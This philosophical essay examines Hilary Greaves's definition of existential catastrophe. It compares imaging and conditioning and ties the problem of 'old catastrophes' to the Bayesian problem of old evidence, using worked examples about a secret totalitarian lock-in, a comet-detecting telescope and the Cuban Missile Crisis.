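This also shows a weakness of imaging that she doesn't discuss. Suppose despair would end the resistance 60% of the time. Imaging on D then gives a loss of 57%, so the discovery passes the lower threshold. But almost all of that loss comes from worlds in which the evidence is misleading, and misleading evidence is very unlikely to come out. If compelling evidence comes out, there is a 98% chance that the regime is locked in, in which case humanity loses little or nothing through despair. The average loss from despair would then be only about one unit of value.

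Statisticians similarly distinguish a treatment's average effect on everyone from its average effect on the people who actually receive it. Imaging on D corresponds to the effect on everyone, which is what we want to know if we are considering planting forged documents. If we want to know how much good it would do to stop a leak that is otherwise going to happen, the effect in the worlds where the leak happens is more relevant, and there D does very little harm. Someone who works on preventing catastrophes usually wants to know the second effect, so a definition that uses only the first can exaggerate the importance of an event like this.

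In the comet case, the news is useful. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a comet is on course to hit the Earth and cause extinction. A telescope would find half of all such comets early enough for an attempt to deflect them, which would succeed 40% of the time. If no comet is coming, there is a 0.01% chance of a false alarm, which does no harm. A surviving humanity's future is worth 100. With the telescope in place, the expected value is

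0.005 × 40 + 0.005 × 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.2.

If we condition on the telescope finding a comet, the probability of a real comet rises to about 98% and the expected value falls to about 41. That is a loss of 59%, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe at α = 50%. If we image on the discovery, the probability of a comet stays at 1%, but if there is one, people now have a chance to deflect it. The expected value rises to 0.01 × 40 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.4.

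Imaging is clearly better here. Finding the comet is terrible news, but if a comet is coming, it is best to find it early. The participant who anticipated imaging in the 2015 discussion also remarked that if the danger is already real, finding out about it would raise expected value.

### Whether it matters if we call the discovery a catastrophe

Greaves doesn't think her intuition about Secret lock-in is decisive. Someone could reasonably accept that D is an existential catastrophe, because it doesn't seem to follow that anyone should waste resources preventing it. She thinks anything we did to make D less likely would plausibly also make good news about the regime less likely.

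The figures above bear her out. Suppose people are deciding whether to investigate the regime, and that evidence of lock-in comes out only if they do. There is a 5.09% chance that they find it, after which expected value is 6.7. There is a 94.91% chance that they find nothing, which is mildly encouraging and raises expected value to 95. The average is

0.0509 × 6.7 + 0.9491 × 95 = 90.5,

the same as without an investigation. Forbidding the investigation would protect people from a small chance of very bad news and deprive them of a large chance of slightly good news. It would gain them nothing in expectation.

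They might try to cheat by setting up an investigation that could produce only good news. But if they knew that the investigators would hide any evidence of lock-in, a reassuring report would not be evidence against it. Greaves cites a paper by Bernhard Salow on whether anyone can deliberately bias an inquiry towards the conclusion they prefer.

The joke about avoiding research into existential risks was therefore unfair to evidential decision theory, at least in this simple case, because an evidential decision theorist evaluates the act of investigating, and deciding to investigate isn't evidence of lock-in. The suspicion behind the joke is old, though. Gallow explains in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* that causal decision theorists accuse their rivals of favouring acts that provide good news about the world even when those acts make it worse. The evidential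 decision theorist Richard Jeffrey, whom Gallow quotes, saw no effective difference between preferring something as news and preferring it as an act, because "you make the news". However, people who assess the risks of comets and coups mostly don't cause those events.

David Lewis charged in 1981 that evidential decision theory "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree but think Newcomb's problem, the case he relied on, doesn't prove it. Other theories also recommend taking one box, and whatever their faults, they don't recommend hiding from bad news. Isaacs and Levinstein offer a new case in which, they argue, evidential decision theory does mismanage the news. If they are right, we can't assume that conditioning is harmless everywhere just because it is harmless in Secret lock-in.

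The conditioning verdict also causes a more direct problem for someone who follows Bostrom's maxipok rule, because they look only at the probability of an existential catastrophe. Greaves's reply works for someone who instead weighs all the good and bad news by its expected value.

Someone following that rule would decide against building the telescope. Without it, the chance of extinction is 1%. With it, the chance is 0.8%, made up of 0.5% from comets that nobody finds and 0.3% from comets that people find but fail to deflect. The telescope cuts the risk of extinction by a fifth, so it is obviously worth building if it is cheap. But if each discovery of a comet also counts as an existential catastrophe, the chance of at least one existential catastrophe is 1% without the telescope and about 1.01% with it. The chance rises because comets that people find and deflect still count as catastrophes,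 and so do false alarms.

In Secret lock-in, the same rule causes much less trouble. Nearly every history in which people find evidence of lock-in already contains the lock-in, so investigating raises the chance of a history with at least one existential catastrophe only from 10% to 10.09%. Greaves chose a case in which the information is useless, which is where the conditioning verdict does least harm. When people could act on the bad news, counting the discovery as a catastrophe gives them a reason not to investigate.

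### Which takeover, and on whose evidence

Under imaging, the discovery doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, as long as the news does little harm. But Greaves also wants the takeover itself to count as one. One of her objections to the temporal reading was that a permanent dictatorship should count as an existential catastrophe even if people never have reason to believe it is permanent. She doesn't work through whether her own definition gives this result, and the answer depends on how we describe the takeover.

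Before the takeover, the public gave it a 10% chance, and expected value was 99.05. If we image the public's probabilities on "a dictatorship takes over", there is a 10% chance that the regime is locked in and a 90% chance that people eventually overthrow it, so the expected value is 90.5, a loss of 9%. If we instead image them on "a *locked-in* dictatorship takes over", the expected value is 5, a loss of 95%.

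Both descriptions are true of the same coup on the same day, but the coup is an existential catastrophe under one and far from one under the other.

The verdict also depends on whose evidence we use. Suppose members of the inner core know how well their technology works and are 99% sure that any takeover would be permanent. Suppose they too give the takeover only a 10% chance, since an event that the evaluator already expects raises a separate difficulty. Imaging their probabilities on "a dictatorship takes over" reduces expected value from 90.6 to 5.95, a loss of 93%. In the table comparing the two groups, the takeover figures use each group's evidence beforehand, and the discovery figures use its evidence afterwards.

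| Supposed event | Method | Loss on the public's evidence | Loss on the inner core's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dictatorship takes over | Imaging | 9% | 93% |
| A locked-in dictatorship takes over | Imaging | 95% | 94% |
| Evidence of lock-in comes out | Imaging | 0% | 0% |
| Evidence of lock-in comes out | Conditioning | 93% | 16% |

Under the plain description, only the dictators can correctly call their coup an existential catastrophe. Greaves accepts that an event's status is relative to an evaluator, but this case is uncomfortable because the people who suffer the loss can't correctly describe it that way.

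We could avoid the problem by always using the fuller description, but we would have to limit how full it can be. A complete description of the coup would include everything that followed from it, and imaging on that description would give us the value of the actual future. The definition would then be the same as the actual-outcome definition. Helping a stranger across the road would again count as an existential catastrophe if we described it as "helping a stranger and thereby causing a dictatorship a century later".

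A more promising rule is to describe an event by what is true of it when it happens, and to leave out what happens afterwards. The rule allows "A regime takes over with weapons and surveillance that no resistance could defeat", but not "A regime takes over and lasts for ever", which describes the regime's future. The first description is enough, because anyone who supposes that such a regime takes over should expect it to last. The rule would also let us count the release of a chemical that will make everyone infertile as a catastrophe, even if nobody suspects the chemical is dangerous.

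The rule is still vague about how much of the regime's situation belongs to the takeover, such as whether to include the weakness of its opponents or the loyalty of the army. Some of this vagueness may be harmless, as it is with α. But α only affects events near the threshold, whereas changing how we describe the takeover can move the loss from 9% to 95%.

Published discussion of Greaves's paper seems to have focused on other matters. In his 2024 commentary, Vasco Grilo quotes her distinction between senses of "brings about" but doesn't dispute it. His main objection is that if humans died out, another intelligent and sentient species would probably evolve, in which case human extinction would not be an existential catastrophe.

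His argument happens to provide a second example of how much the description can matter. Grilo considers an asteroid impact like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs. He assumes that a new intelligent species would take 132 million years to evolve on average, and that it would have a billion years in which to do so. On a simple model in which its arrival is equally likely at any time, the chance that none appears is

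e^(−1000/132) ≈ 0.05%.

If malevolent AI caused our extinction, by contrast, he thinks the chance of another such species gaining control of the future would be negligible. So human extinction might lose almost none of the future's expected value or almost all of it, depending on the cause. Suppose 70% of the imaged probability went to extinction by asteroid and 30% to extinction by AI. If new species would be about as good as humans, as Grilo expects, the loss would be about 30%. Human extinction would then fail the test at α = 50%, although extinction by AI would easily pass it.

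The asteroid figure also depends heavily on the evaluator. Grilo gets his average of 132 million years by doubling the 66 million years since the last such extinction, which is weak evidence. Greaves lists the rise of intelligence among the steps that may have been unlikely beforehand. Someone who uses the same model but expects an average of 10 billion years would put the chance of a new intelligent species evolving within a billion years at only about 10%. For that person, the future would lose about 90% of its expected value if an asteroid drove humans extinct.

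One way to reduce the dependence on the evaluator is to choose a better-informed one. In the discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's 2015 report, readers asked what it meant by objective probabilities. One of the two authors replied that his own account of them was unfinished. To define existential risk, he suggested imagining the probabilities of an outside observer who is well-informed but not perfectly informed.

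How well-informed the observer has to be depends on how we suppose events. With conditioning, an observer who is 70% sure of the lock-in starts with an expected value of 33.5, and learning of the leaked evidence would reduce it to about 5.1. This is a loss of 85%, so the discovery counts as a catastrophe for the observer as well as for the public. At α = 50%, it stops counting only if the observer is already about 95% sure of the lock-in. With imaging, the discovery doesn't count however little the observer knows. The takeover can still count, but on the plain description, and with the takeover again at 10%, it does so at α = 50% only for an observer who thinks there is at least about a 55% chance that a dictatorship would be locked in.

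Another reply in the 2015 discussion proposed using hindsight to assess past expected values with the information we have now. This fits what people would naturally say after discovering the lock-in, that the takeover had been the catastrophe all along. They would have to use what they had learned about the regime's technology while setting aside their knowledge that the takeover had happened. On that basis, a takeover would have had a 98% chance of being permanent and would have reduced expected value from 90.7 to 6.7. The loss is 93%, as it was under conditioning, but it now comes from the takeover rather than the discovery.

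## A catastrophe already known or expected

Judging a takeover in hindsight requires setting aside the knowledge that it happened. Greaves imagines that a permanent totalitarian lock-in, L, occurred in 2010 and that everyone has known about it ever since. If someone asks in 2023 whether L was an existential catastrophe, the answer is surely yes. But by then the evidential probability of L is 1, so her definition seems to imply that it wasn't.

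Suppose, for illustration, that the future is worth 10 with the lock-in, 100 without it and 0 if humanity goes extinct. In 2023, expected value is 10. L happened in every world that the evaluator still considers possible, so conditioning on L leaves every probability unchanged, and imaging on L has no probability to move. Expected value therefore stays at 10, the loss is zero, and L fails the test at any α. Greaves calls this the "problem of old catastrophes".

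The result for imaging depends on centering, the rule that worlds where the event happens keep all their probability. Dropping that rule doesn't help, because we would then compare the lock-in that happened with an average lock-in rather than with no lock-in. Suppose that in 2010 the regime was equally likely to turn out harsh, with a future worth 5, or mild, with a future worth 15. By 2023 people know that it is mild, so expected value is 15. Uncentered imaging on L restores the even chances of 2010 and gives 10, a loss of 33%. If the regime had turned out harsh, the same operation would raise expected value from 5 to 10, and the lock-in would look like an improvement.

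### Mercury's orbit

Philosophers of science have argued about a similar problem since 1980. Bayesians, who represent rational belief by probabilities, usually hold that evidence confirms a theory if the theory is more probable given the evidence than it was before. Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, objected that on this account a fact everyone already knows can't confirm a new theory.

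His main example is the orbit of Mercury. The point where the planet comes closest to the sun shifts slightly over time, and Newtonian physics couldn't explain all of the shift. In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravitation by showing that it could. Physicists found the argument enormously forceful, although astronomers had established the anomaly more than half a century earlier. If E is already certain, P(E) and P(E given T) are both 1, so

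P(T given E) = P(T) × P(E given T) / P(E) = P(T).

Glymour argues that the problem remains even if nobody is ever completely certain of an observation, because near-certainty causes almost the same trouble. Suppose T implies E and has a probability of 20%. If E has a probability of 50%, learning E doubles the probability of T to 40%. If E has a probability of 99%, learning it raises the probability of T only to 20.2%.

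### A disaster that everyone expects

Whether a catastrophe is old is also a matter of degree. Greaves discusses only the case where the event is certain, so the following calculation is not hers. Let the future be worth 10 if an event C happens and 100 if it doesn't, and let p be the current probability of C. Expected value is then 100 − 90p, and imaging on C reduces it to 10.

| Chance of C beforehand | Expected value as things stand | Loss from imaging on C | Share of expected value lost |
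|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91 | 81 | 89% |
| 50% | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 90% | 19 | 9 | 47% |
| 99% | 10.9 | 0.9 | 8% |

At α = 50%, C stops being an existential catastrophe once its probability exceeds about 89%. A milder disaster stops qualifying at a lower probability. If the future with C were worth 40, C would fail the test at any probability above one in three. Extinction, by contrast, leaves nothing of value, so it removes 100% of the remaining expected value however likely it already was, and fails the test only when it is certain.

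The effect on priorities could be perverse. If people can still prevent C, doing so raises expected value by 9 when C has a 10% chance and by 89.1 when it has a 99% chance. Yet C counts as an existential catastrophe only in the first case. Someone following Bostrom's maxipok rule, who tries only to make existential catastrophes less likely, would stop prioritizing C once it became almost certain.

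### Going back to an earlier time

Greaves suggests two answers to the problem of old catastrophes. The first is that an event can be an existential catastrophe relative to one time but not another. It may be false in 2023 that L *is* an existential catastrophe, but if we ask whether L *was* one when it occurred, we should use the evidential probabilities from before it occurred or "was determined to occur". If people in 2009 gave L a 10% chance, it removed 89% of expected value by their evidence, so we can truly say in 2023 that it was an existential catastrophe.

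A similar approach solves part of the problem of old evidence. Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, distinguishes confirming a theory from being evidence for it. Confirmation happens once, when someone learns E and becomes more confident of T. E remains evidence for T afterwards because it once confirmed T. Likewise, L could still count as a catastrophe in 2023 because it once passed the test.

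Eells offers this solution for evidence that arrives after the theory. Mercury's orbit is a harder case because the theory came after the evidence, so people never had the theory without the evidence. Catastrophes are mostly like the easier case. People in 2009 could already think about how good the future would be with and without a lock-in, so there is an earlier assessment to go back to.

Choosing the time is difficult. Glymour notes that with a coin, we naturally use the probability just before the toss. But belief in Mercury's anomaly grew gradually, so no single date marks when it became known. Urbain Le Verrier first calculated the anomaly in the middle of the nineteenth century, and Simon Newcomb got a substantially higher figure around 1890. Both had used an approximation, so the whole anomaly might have been a mathematical error. That possibility remained open until 1912, when Eric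 Doolittle obtained almost the same value as Newcomb by a different method.

A regime that conquers the world one country at a time could produce the same pattern. Suppose the chance of permanent lock-in was 10% in 1980, 50% in 1995, 90% in 2005 and 99% in 2009. By the figures in the table, the lock-in was an existential catastrophe at α = 50% relative to 1980 and 1995, but not relative to 2005 or 2009. Choosing a date before the lock-in "was determined to occur" doesn't settle which of these dates to use, because people can often predict an event long before anything makes it inevitable.

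If we use a much earlier date, when hardly anyone expected the event, we also adopt that period's other gaps in knowledge and beliefs that we have since given up. Glymour imagines that someone had measured the bending of light by the sun around 1900. A later physicist who judged how strongly this supported Einstein by adopting nineteenth-century beliefs would have found the bending quite probable already, because of the theories people held then. Similarly, an evaluator in 1950 might not have foreseen the lock-in but might have expected a nuclear war to ruin the future anyway. If she valued the future at 15 as things stood and at 10 with a lock-in, the lock-in would remove only a third of its expected value.

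A different approach is to remove only the fact in question from today's evidence. Eells describes a version that Brian Skyrms suggested to him. We start from an initial set of probabilities, add everything we have learned except E, and see whether adding E would make T more probable. The order of learning then doesn't matter. In Eells's example, the probability of T is initially 50%, and is 70% given E alone, 90% given F alone and 80% given both. Learning E first raises the probability of T by 20 points, but learning it after F lowers that probability by 10. On Skyrms's method, E counts against T in both cases, because the probability of T is 80% with all the evidence and 90% without E.

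For the lock-in, this would mean taking everything people know in 2023 except that L occurred. However, Sprenger (2015) explains in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* that a piece of old evidence may be entangled with other things we know. After thirteen years, people also know about the regime's police, its courts and the failure of every uprising. If we delete only the statement that L occurred, the rest might still make it 99% likely, in which case the loss would be 8%.

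If we also delete everything that depends on L, we have to say what people would believe instead, which is hard. Van Fraassen (1988) argues in *The problem of old evidence* that astronomers could have remained ignorant of Mercury's anomaly until 1915 only if science had developed very differently over the previous century, and he sees no reason to be confident that a scientific community with that history would have taken Einstein seriously. It is at least as hard to say what people living under a world dictatorship in 2023 would believe if they had somehow not noticed the dictatorship.

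### Whether confirmation theory must have an answer

Greaves's second answer is a "partners in guilt" response. She argues that the problem of old evidence must surely have an adequate solution, and that there is every reason to think an analogous solution will work for old catastrophes. If so, we don't need to know what the solution is.

Philosophers have not agreed on a solution to the problem of old evidence. Sprenger called it one of the most troubling and persistent challenges for Bayesian confirmation theory 35 years after Glymour raised it. Bayesian Spectacles' *The Problem of Old Evidence* quotes the same description from a later book by Sprenger and Stephan Hartmann. This disagreement doesn't show that no solution exists, but a more serious worry is that the right solution for evidence might have no counterpart for catastrophes.

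In one of the best-known proposals, Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that Einstein's theory was confirmed by the discovery that it *implies* the known facts about Mercury. That discovery was new in 1915, even though the facts were old. To allow for such discoveries, Garber gave up the usual assumption that a rational person already knows every logical consequence of every theory. Glymour had considered the idea and thought it correct in a sense, but he believed that the important connection between theory and evidence was more than implication.

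People have understood the logical connection between the lock-in and the loss of humanity's future since 2010, so nobody in 2023 needs to discover it. Garber's solution, if it is right, therefore does not help with old catastrophes.

Garber's proposal may not be right. Van Fraassen objects that its formal conditions barely restrict what "T implies E" means. The main condition guarantees that anyone certain of T and of "T implies E" is also certain of E, but this would still hold if "T implies E" just meant "T and E". Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, finds it bizarre that a purely mathematical truth should confirm a theory about the physical world. He also points out that Einstein described the motion of Mercury, not a piece of logic, as an important confirmation of his theory.

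Howson's own solution would carry over better. He treats a probability as a relation between a proposition and whatever background information we choose, so we can leave out the known facts about Mercury. We then ask how much more probable those facts are if Einstein's theory is true than if it is false. If they were certain given the theory and had a 1% probability otherwise, they would multiply the odds on the theory by 100, whether astronomers observed them in 1850 or 1920.

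Greaves's evidential probabilities are also relative to a body of evidence, so she could use evidence that omits the lock-in. This would slightly change her definition, which uses all the evidence an evaluator has at a given time. But we would still have to separate the lock-in from everything else people know because of it.

The solution to the problem of old evidence may be to stop defining confirmation as an increase in probability. Glymour leaned this way. He thought that whether evidence supports a theory depends on objective features of the two, and that degrees of belief are at best a by-product. By analogy, whether an event is a catastrophe would depend on what it does to the world, and not on anyone's evidence. So even if confirmation theory must have an answer to the problem, the analogous answer for catastrophes might require giving up Greaves's definition. She accepts that readers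 troubled by old catastrophes might reasonably prefer a definition that uses objective chances and how they change over time.

### Comparing with a world without the event

Both of Greaves's answers compare expected value as things stand with expected value on the supposition that the event happens. We could instead compare expected value on the supposition that the event happens with expected value on the supposition that it doesn't. Sprenger describes a similar change that David Christensen proposed for confirmation in 1999. Christensen's measure subtracts the probability of a theory T given *not*-E from its probability given evidence E, instead of measuring how far E raises the probability of T above its present level. The difference can be large even if E is already 99% likely.

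Christensen's measure is undefined if E is certain, because the probability of T given not-E is the probability of "T and not-E" divided by the probability of not-E, which is zero. Imaging involves no such division. For each world where the lock-in happened, we ask what the chances of various futures would have been if it hadn't, and move the probability accordingly. Rabinowicz notes in his comparison of Sobel and Lewis that such chances can make sense even when the supposition has zero probability. This gives imaging an advantage over conditioning that Greaves doesn't mention.

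The revised test, with p_notC for the probabilities after imaging on the absence of C, is

E[V,p_notC] − E[V,p_C] > α(E[V,p_notC] − E[V,p_X]).

In the lock-in example, the left side is 100 − 10 = 90, and the total that could be lost is 100. The loss is 90% whether the evaluator gives the lock-in a probability of 10%, 99% or 100%, so the lock-in passes the revised test at α = 50% in both 2009 and 2023. For events nobody expects, the revised test gives almost the same result as the original, because supposing that such an event doesn't happen changes very little.

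Under the revised definition, an existential catastrophe would have to make expected value much lower than it would otherwise be, rather than lower it from its present level. For past events, the extinction in the baseline would also have to occur at the time of the event, because extinction in 2023 couldn't take away the value of the years from 2010 to 2023.

We would also have to decide how the event fails to happen. Suppose the conspirators behind the lock-in had been an hour from success. If we hold the past fixed, "if the lock-in hadn't occurred" might mean that their plan failed at the last moment. Suppose they would then have had a 90% chance of succeeding at another attempt. The future without the lock-in of 2010 would be worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19, and the loss would be only 47%. If we suppose instead that the conspirators never met, the loss is 90%.

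This is a source of vagueness, but the low figure now has a better justification. If a lock-in was almost bound to happen by 2010, humanity lost most of its prospects earlier, when the conspirators became so powerful. Under the original test, a forecast alone could have the same effect, even if someone could easily have stopped the conspirators.

### Preventing the bad and promoting the good

Prior probability also explains when the same act both prevents a catastrophe and promotes a eucatastrophe, an event that raises expected value as much as a catastrophe lowers it. In Greaves's model of a good proposition S and its negation, making S more likely does both, unless S is already nearly certain or nearly impossible.

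The event C in the table can serve as not-S. When C has a 50% chance, supposing that it happens lowers expected value by 45, and supposing that it doesn't raises expected value by 45, a change of 82% of existing expected value in each case. If a eucatastrophe has to add at least half of existing expected value, then C is an existential catastrophe and its absence is a eucatastrophe whenever the chance of C is between about 37% and 89%.

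Outside that range, only one label applies. When C has a 10% chance, avoiding it raises expected value from 91 to 100, which is too small a gain to be a eucatastrophe. When C has a 99% chance, it is no longer a catastrophe, but avoiding it would be a eucatastrophe because expected value would rise about ninefold. So a planner who counted eucatastrophes as well as catastrophes wouldn't neglect a disaster that everyone expects. Reducing the chance of C by one percentage point adds 0.9 to expected value whichever label applies.

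The revised test would remove this asymmetry, because it always compares a future worth 100 with one worth 10. But if we measured eucatastrophes the same way, every ordinary day on which nobody started a nuclear war could count as one. Greaves uses a narrow notion of an "event" to exclude never settling another planet, and that notion would exclude such days too.

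## The Cuban Missile Crisis: objective chances instead of evidence

Evidential probabilities change whenever the evaluator learns something, which is a problem when the catastrophe is in the past. Objective chances don't change in this way, and Greaves considers a definition that uses them. Her example is from October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. She reports that President John F. Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Such a figure could describe either what Kennedy knew or the objective chance of war.

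### Where Kennedy's figure comes from

The source is Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen. The engineer Martin Hellman writes in *CMC at 60* (2022) that Sorensen quotes the president as giving these odds for war, without specifying nuclear war. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50*, in Foreign Affairs, also has "escalation to war", but an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012) has "nuclear war", and Greaves adds "all-out". If half of the possible wars would have stayed conventional, odds of war between one in three and even would put the odds of nuclear war between one in six and one in four. It is also unclear when Kennedy made the estimate. Greaves applies it to the time of the crisis, while Hellman writes elsewhere that Kennedy made it later.

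Hellman reports that Kennedy's advisers gave very different estimates of the risk. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, feared that he might not survive. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the risk at one in 100, and C. Douglas Dillon, another participant in the White House meetings, thought there was no real risk of a nuclear exchange.

Decades later, Americans learned that the Soviet Union had also sent tactical nuclear weapons to Cuba, for use against an invasion. The Harvard Gazette (2007) reports that Soviet field commanders could have fired them without further orders from Moscow, and that most of Kennedy's advisers had urged him to bomb the missile sites and then invade. If there was an objective chance of war, it depended on those weapons whether or not anyone in Washington knew about them.

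### Whether there are chances above physics

Microphysical chances follow from the laws of fundamental physics and the exact physical state of the world. Greaves thinks they are unsuitable for defining existential catastrophe. If physics is deterministic, the actual future has had a probability of 1 all along. Expected value then always equals the actual value of history, so it never falls, and even extinction would not count as an existential catastrophe. Kennedy's estimate would also be wrong, because the chance of war in 1962 would have been zero.

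Schaffer (2007), in *Deterministic Chance?*, argues that a deterministic world has no chances other than 0 and 1. Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, sets out Schaffer's reasons before rejecting them. One relies on David Lewis's "Principal Principle", by which, if you know that an event has a 30% chance, you should be 30% confident that it will happen, unless you have evidence about the outcome that goes beyond its chance. But someone who knew all the laws and the whole past of a deterministic world could deduce the outcome, so her confidence should be 0% or 100%, and the chance must be too. Schaffer also argues that an event with a chance above zero must be possible given the same laws and the same past, and that in a deterministic world only one future is. Finally, he argues that chances have to follow from laws, and that deterministic laws yield none between 0 and 1.

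Glynn replies that sciences other than physics have laws too. Suppose two pea plants are crossed, and each carries one gene for round peas, one for wrinkled, one for yellow and one for green. Round and yellow are dominant, so by Mendel's laws the offspring has a 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16 chance of having round, green peas. This is true even if the exact state of the molecules already settles the outcome. Glynn avoids a contradiction by making chance relative to a level of description, just as everyone already makes it relative to a time, so the genetic chance can be 3/16 while the microphysical chance is 0 or 1. He also answers the argument about belief by pointing out that knowing where every molecule is gives you evidence about the peas beyond their genetic chance, so the Principal Principle doesn't require you to be 3/16 confident.

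Schaffer replies that the laws of physics and the exact initial state of the universe together entail every detail of history, so laws like Mendel's seem to add nothing. Glynn answers that we can't infer from the laws of physics and the initial state what happens *in general* when plants of a certain genetic type cross, because plants of the same type can differ in countless microscopic ways.

A critic could still say that the 3/16 only measures our ignorance. *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* points out that people who deny that there are chances in a deterministic world can translate everyday claims about chance into claims about epistemic probability, which reflects what someone knows.

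List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent Chance*, try to show that higher-level chance is more than this. In one of their examples, the state of a system is a number between 0 and 1. At each step, a number up to ½ doubles, and a larger number s becomes 2 − 2s. The system is deterministic. Suppose we describe it only as "A" when the number is at most ½ and as "B" when it is larger. If the number starts at 0.2, it becomes 0.4, so the history is A, A. If it starts at 0.3, it becomes 0.6, so the history is A, B. At this level, the same past can lead to different futures, and a chance of ½ for each fits the conditions on chance that List and Pivato adapt from Schaffer. They think that in his argument, Schaffer mistakenly judges the chance of an event described at one level by facts that can only be stated at another.

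They also offer a test, by which a probability is purely epistemic if it would become 0 or 1 once we knew the whole past, as described at the relevant level. For example, the 1/36 probability of a double one is a chance before someone throws two dice, but once the dice have landed behind a screen, it reflects only our ignorance of the result.

By this test, Kennedy's estimate was probably a mixture. Suppose, with invented figures, that he thought it 50% likely that there were tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba, and that the chance of war was 60% if there were and 20% if there weren't. His evidence supported a 40% probability of war. But the weapons were there, so the objective chance of war, described at the level of politics and armies, was 60%.

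### What the 2015 authors meant by objective

Cotton-Barratt and Ord specify "objective probabilities" without saying which kind. In the online discussion of their report, one of them said this was deliberate, because the literature on how to understand objective probability is large and they didn't want to tie their definition to one account. His rough view was that we can average the subjective probabilities of many hypothetical observers, given some objective way of weighting the observers. A reader objected that averaging subjective opinions can't produce anything objective. The author then fell back on the well-informed but imperfect outside observer.

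That observer can give the same probability as higher-level chance. If she knew everything about the politics and armed forces of 1962 but nothing about the molecules, the Principal Principle would require her to give war a probability of 60% in the example above. If she didn't know about the tactical weapons, she would say 40%. So deciding how much the observer knows is much like choosing a level of description.

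### A fall in value between two times

Greaves calls the chances that belong to ordinary large-scale descriptions of the world "macrotheoretical". Let p_t be these chances at time t. On the definition she considers, an existential catastrophe occurs between an earlier time t1 and a later time t2 if

E[V,p_t1] − E[V,p_t2] > α(E[V,p_t1] − E[V,p_t1,X]).

The left side is how far expected value falls between the two times. The right side is the fraction α of the expected value that immediate, painless extinction would have removed at t1. (The formula in her working paper has t2 in the last term, but her explanation has t1, which fits the wording of the definition.) Imaging is still needed for the extinction baseline, but not for the catastrophe itself.

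Using objective chances handles the secret lock-in well. Suppose a takeover had a 10% chance of happening, the regime's technology would make it permanent, and the future is worth 5 under the regime and 100 otherwise. Expected value falls from 90.5 to 5 when the regime takes power, a loss of 94%, whatever the public believes. It stays at 5 when people discover the lock-in, because the chance of recovery was already zero.

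The definition also avoids two difficulties with imaging. The loss from the takeover no longer depends on whether we describe it as "a dictatorship" or "a locked-in dictatorship", because we compare two times instead of supposing an event under a description. The discovery also doesn't count as a catastrophe merely because false evidence would have led people to despair if the regime had been weak. But if the regime really were weak and false reports destroyed the resistance, the chance of recovery would fall, and the definition would correctly count that loss.

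Using objective chances works equally well for past catastrophes. If a permanent lock-in occurred in 2010, people in 2023 can compare the chances just before it with the chances just after, because knowing that it happened doesn't change either set of chances.

However, the definition can date a catastrophe surprisingly early. In the earlier example, the chance of a lock-in rose from 10% in 1980 to 50% in 1995, 90% in 2005 and 99% in 2009. If these were objective chances, expected value fell by 40% between 1980 and 1995, by 65% between 1995 and 2005, and by only 8% between 2009 and the lock-in in 2010. At α = 50%, a catastrophe occurred between 1995 and 2005, before any regime had taken over the world. This is defensible if the conspirators were gaining power during those years, because humanity's prospects really were disappearing. A forecast alone could cause such a fall in expected value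 if the probabilities were evidential, but not if they were objective chances.

A drawback of the formula is that it identifies a period rather than an event. If a coup and a large earthquake happen on the same day, we can't tell which was the catastrophe by comparing the chances before and after. We have to ask what the chances would have been without the coup, or without the earthquake. Someone planning for the future has to ask similar questions about events that may never happen. Greaves allows for counterfactual changes in chance as well as actual ones, but this brings back some of the questions about closest worlds that comparing two times seemed to avoid.

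### How much expected value the crisis removed

Let p be the chance of war at the height of the crisis, and let f be the share of the future's value that war would destroy on average. If the chance of war beforehand was close to zero, the crisis reduced expected value by p × f.

| Chance of war (p) | War destroys 20% | War destroys 50% | War destroys 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (Bundy) | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% |
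| 1 in 3 (Kennedy's lower figure) | 7% | 17% | 33% |
| 1 in 2 (Kennedy's upper figure) | 10% | 25% | 50% |

At α = 50%, an existential catastrophe requires a loss of *more* than half, so even the largest loss in the table falls just short. If the chance of war was already 10% before the crisis, the largest loss falls to 44%. On Kennedy's figures, the crisis could have been an existential catastrophe only if war would have left humanity with a future worse than extinction.

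The crisis could still have been an existential *risk*, as Greaves says it plausibly was. If war would have destroyed 60% of the future's value, it would have been an existential catastrophe at α = 50%, and on Kennedy's upper figure, the risk of that catastrophe was 50%. The crisis itself would have removed 30% of expected value. But if war would have destroyed only 20% of the future's value, it posed no existential risk at that threshold, however likely war was.

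Estimates of how bad the war would have been vary widely. In the Big Think interview *Where does diplomacy fail, and when does force take over?*, Sorensen describes an exchange that escalates until fallout has spread across the world and the planet "has extinguished itself", which would put f near 100%. The Harvard Gazette reports historians' estimate of 100 million deaths. In *One Step from Nuclear War*, Sherwin (2012) imagines a history of the war with more than 200 million dead in North America and two to four times as many in the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China.

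We can't read f directly off any of these death tolls. The world had about three billion people in 1962, so 100 million deaths would have been roughly 3% of the population. If the survivors had rebuilt within a century or two, humanity might have lost very little of its long-term future, even though the war would have been the worst disaster in history. But if civilisation had never recovered, f could have been close to 100% even with billions of survivors. Kennedy's odds were for war of any kind, so f also has to average over wars in which nobody used nuclear weapons.

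### A danger that passed

Suppose the chance of war did reach 60% and war would have meant extinction. If the future was worth 100 before the crisis, expected value fell to 40. The Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* dates the week of public confrontation from Kennedy's speech on 22 October to 28 October, when the Soviet Union promised to withdraw its missiles, though a much reduced crisis continued for some weeks. By the end of the year, expected value would have been back near 100. On the chance-based definition, humanity suffered an existential catastrophe in October and then had a eucatastrophe, as expected value more than doubled. But comparing early October with the end of December shows almost no loss.

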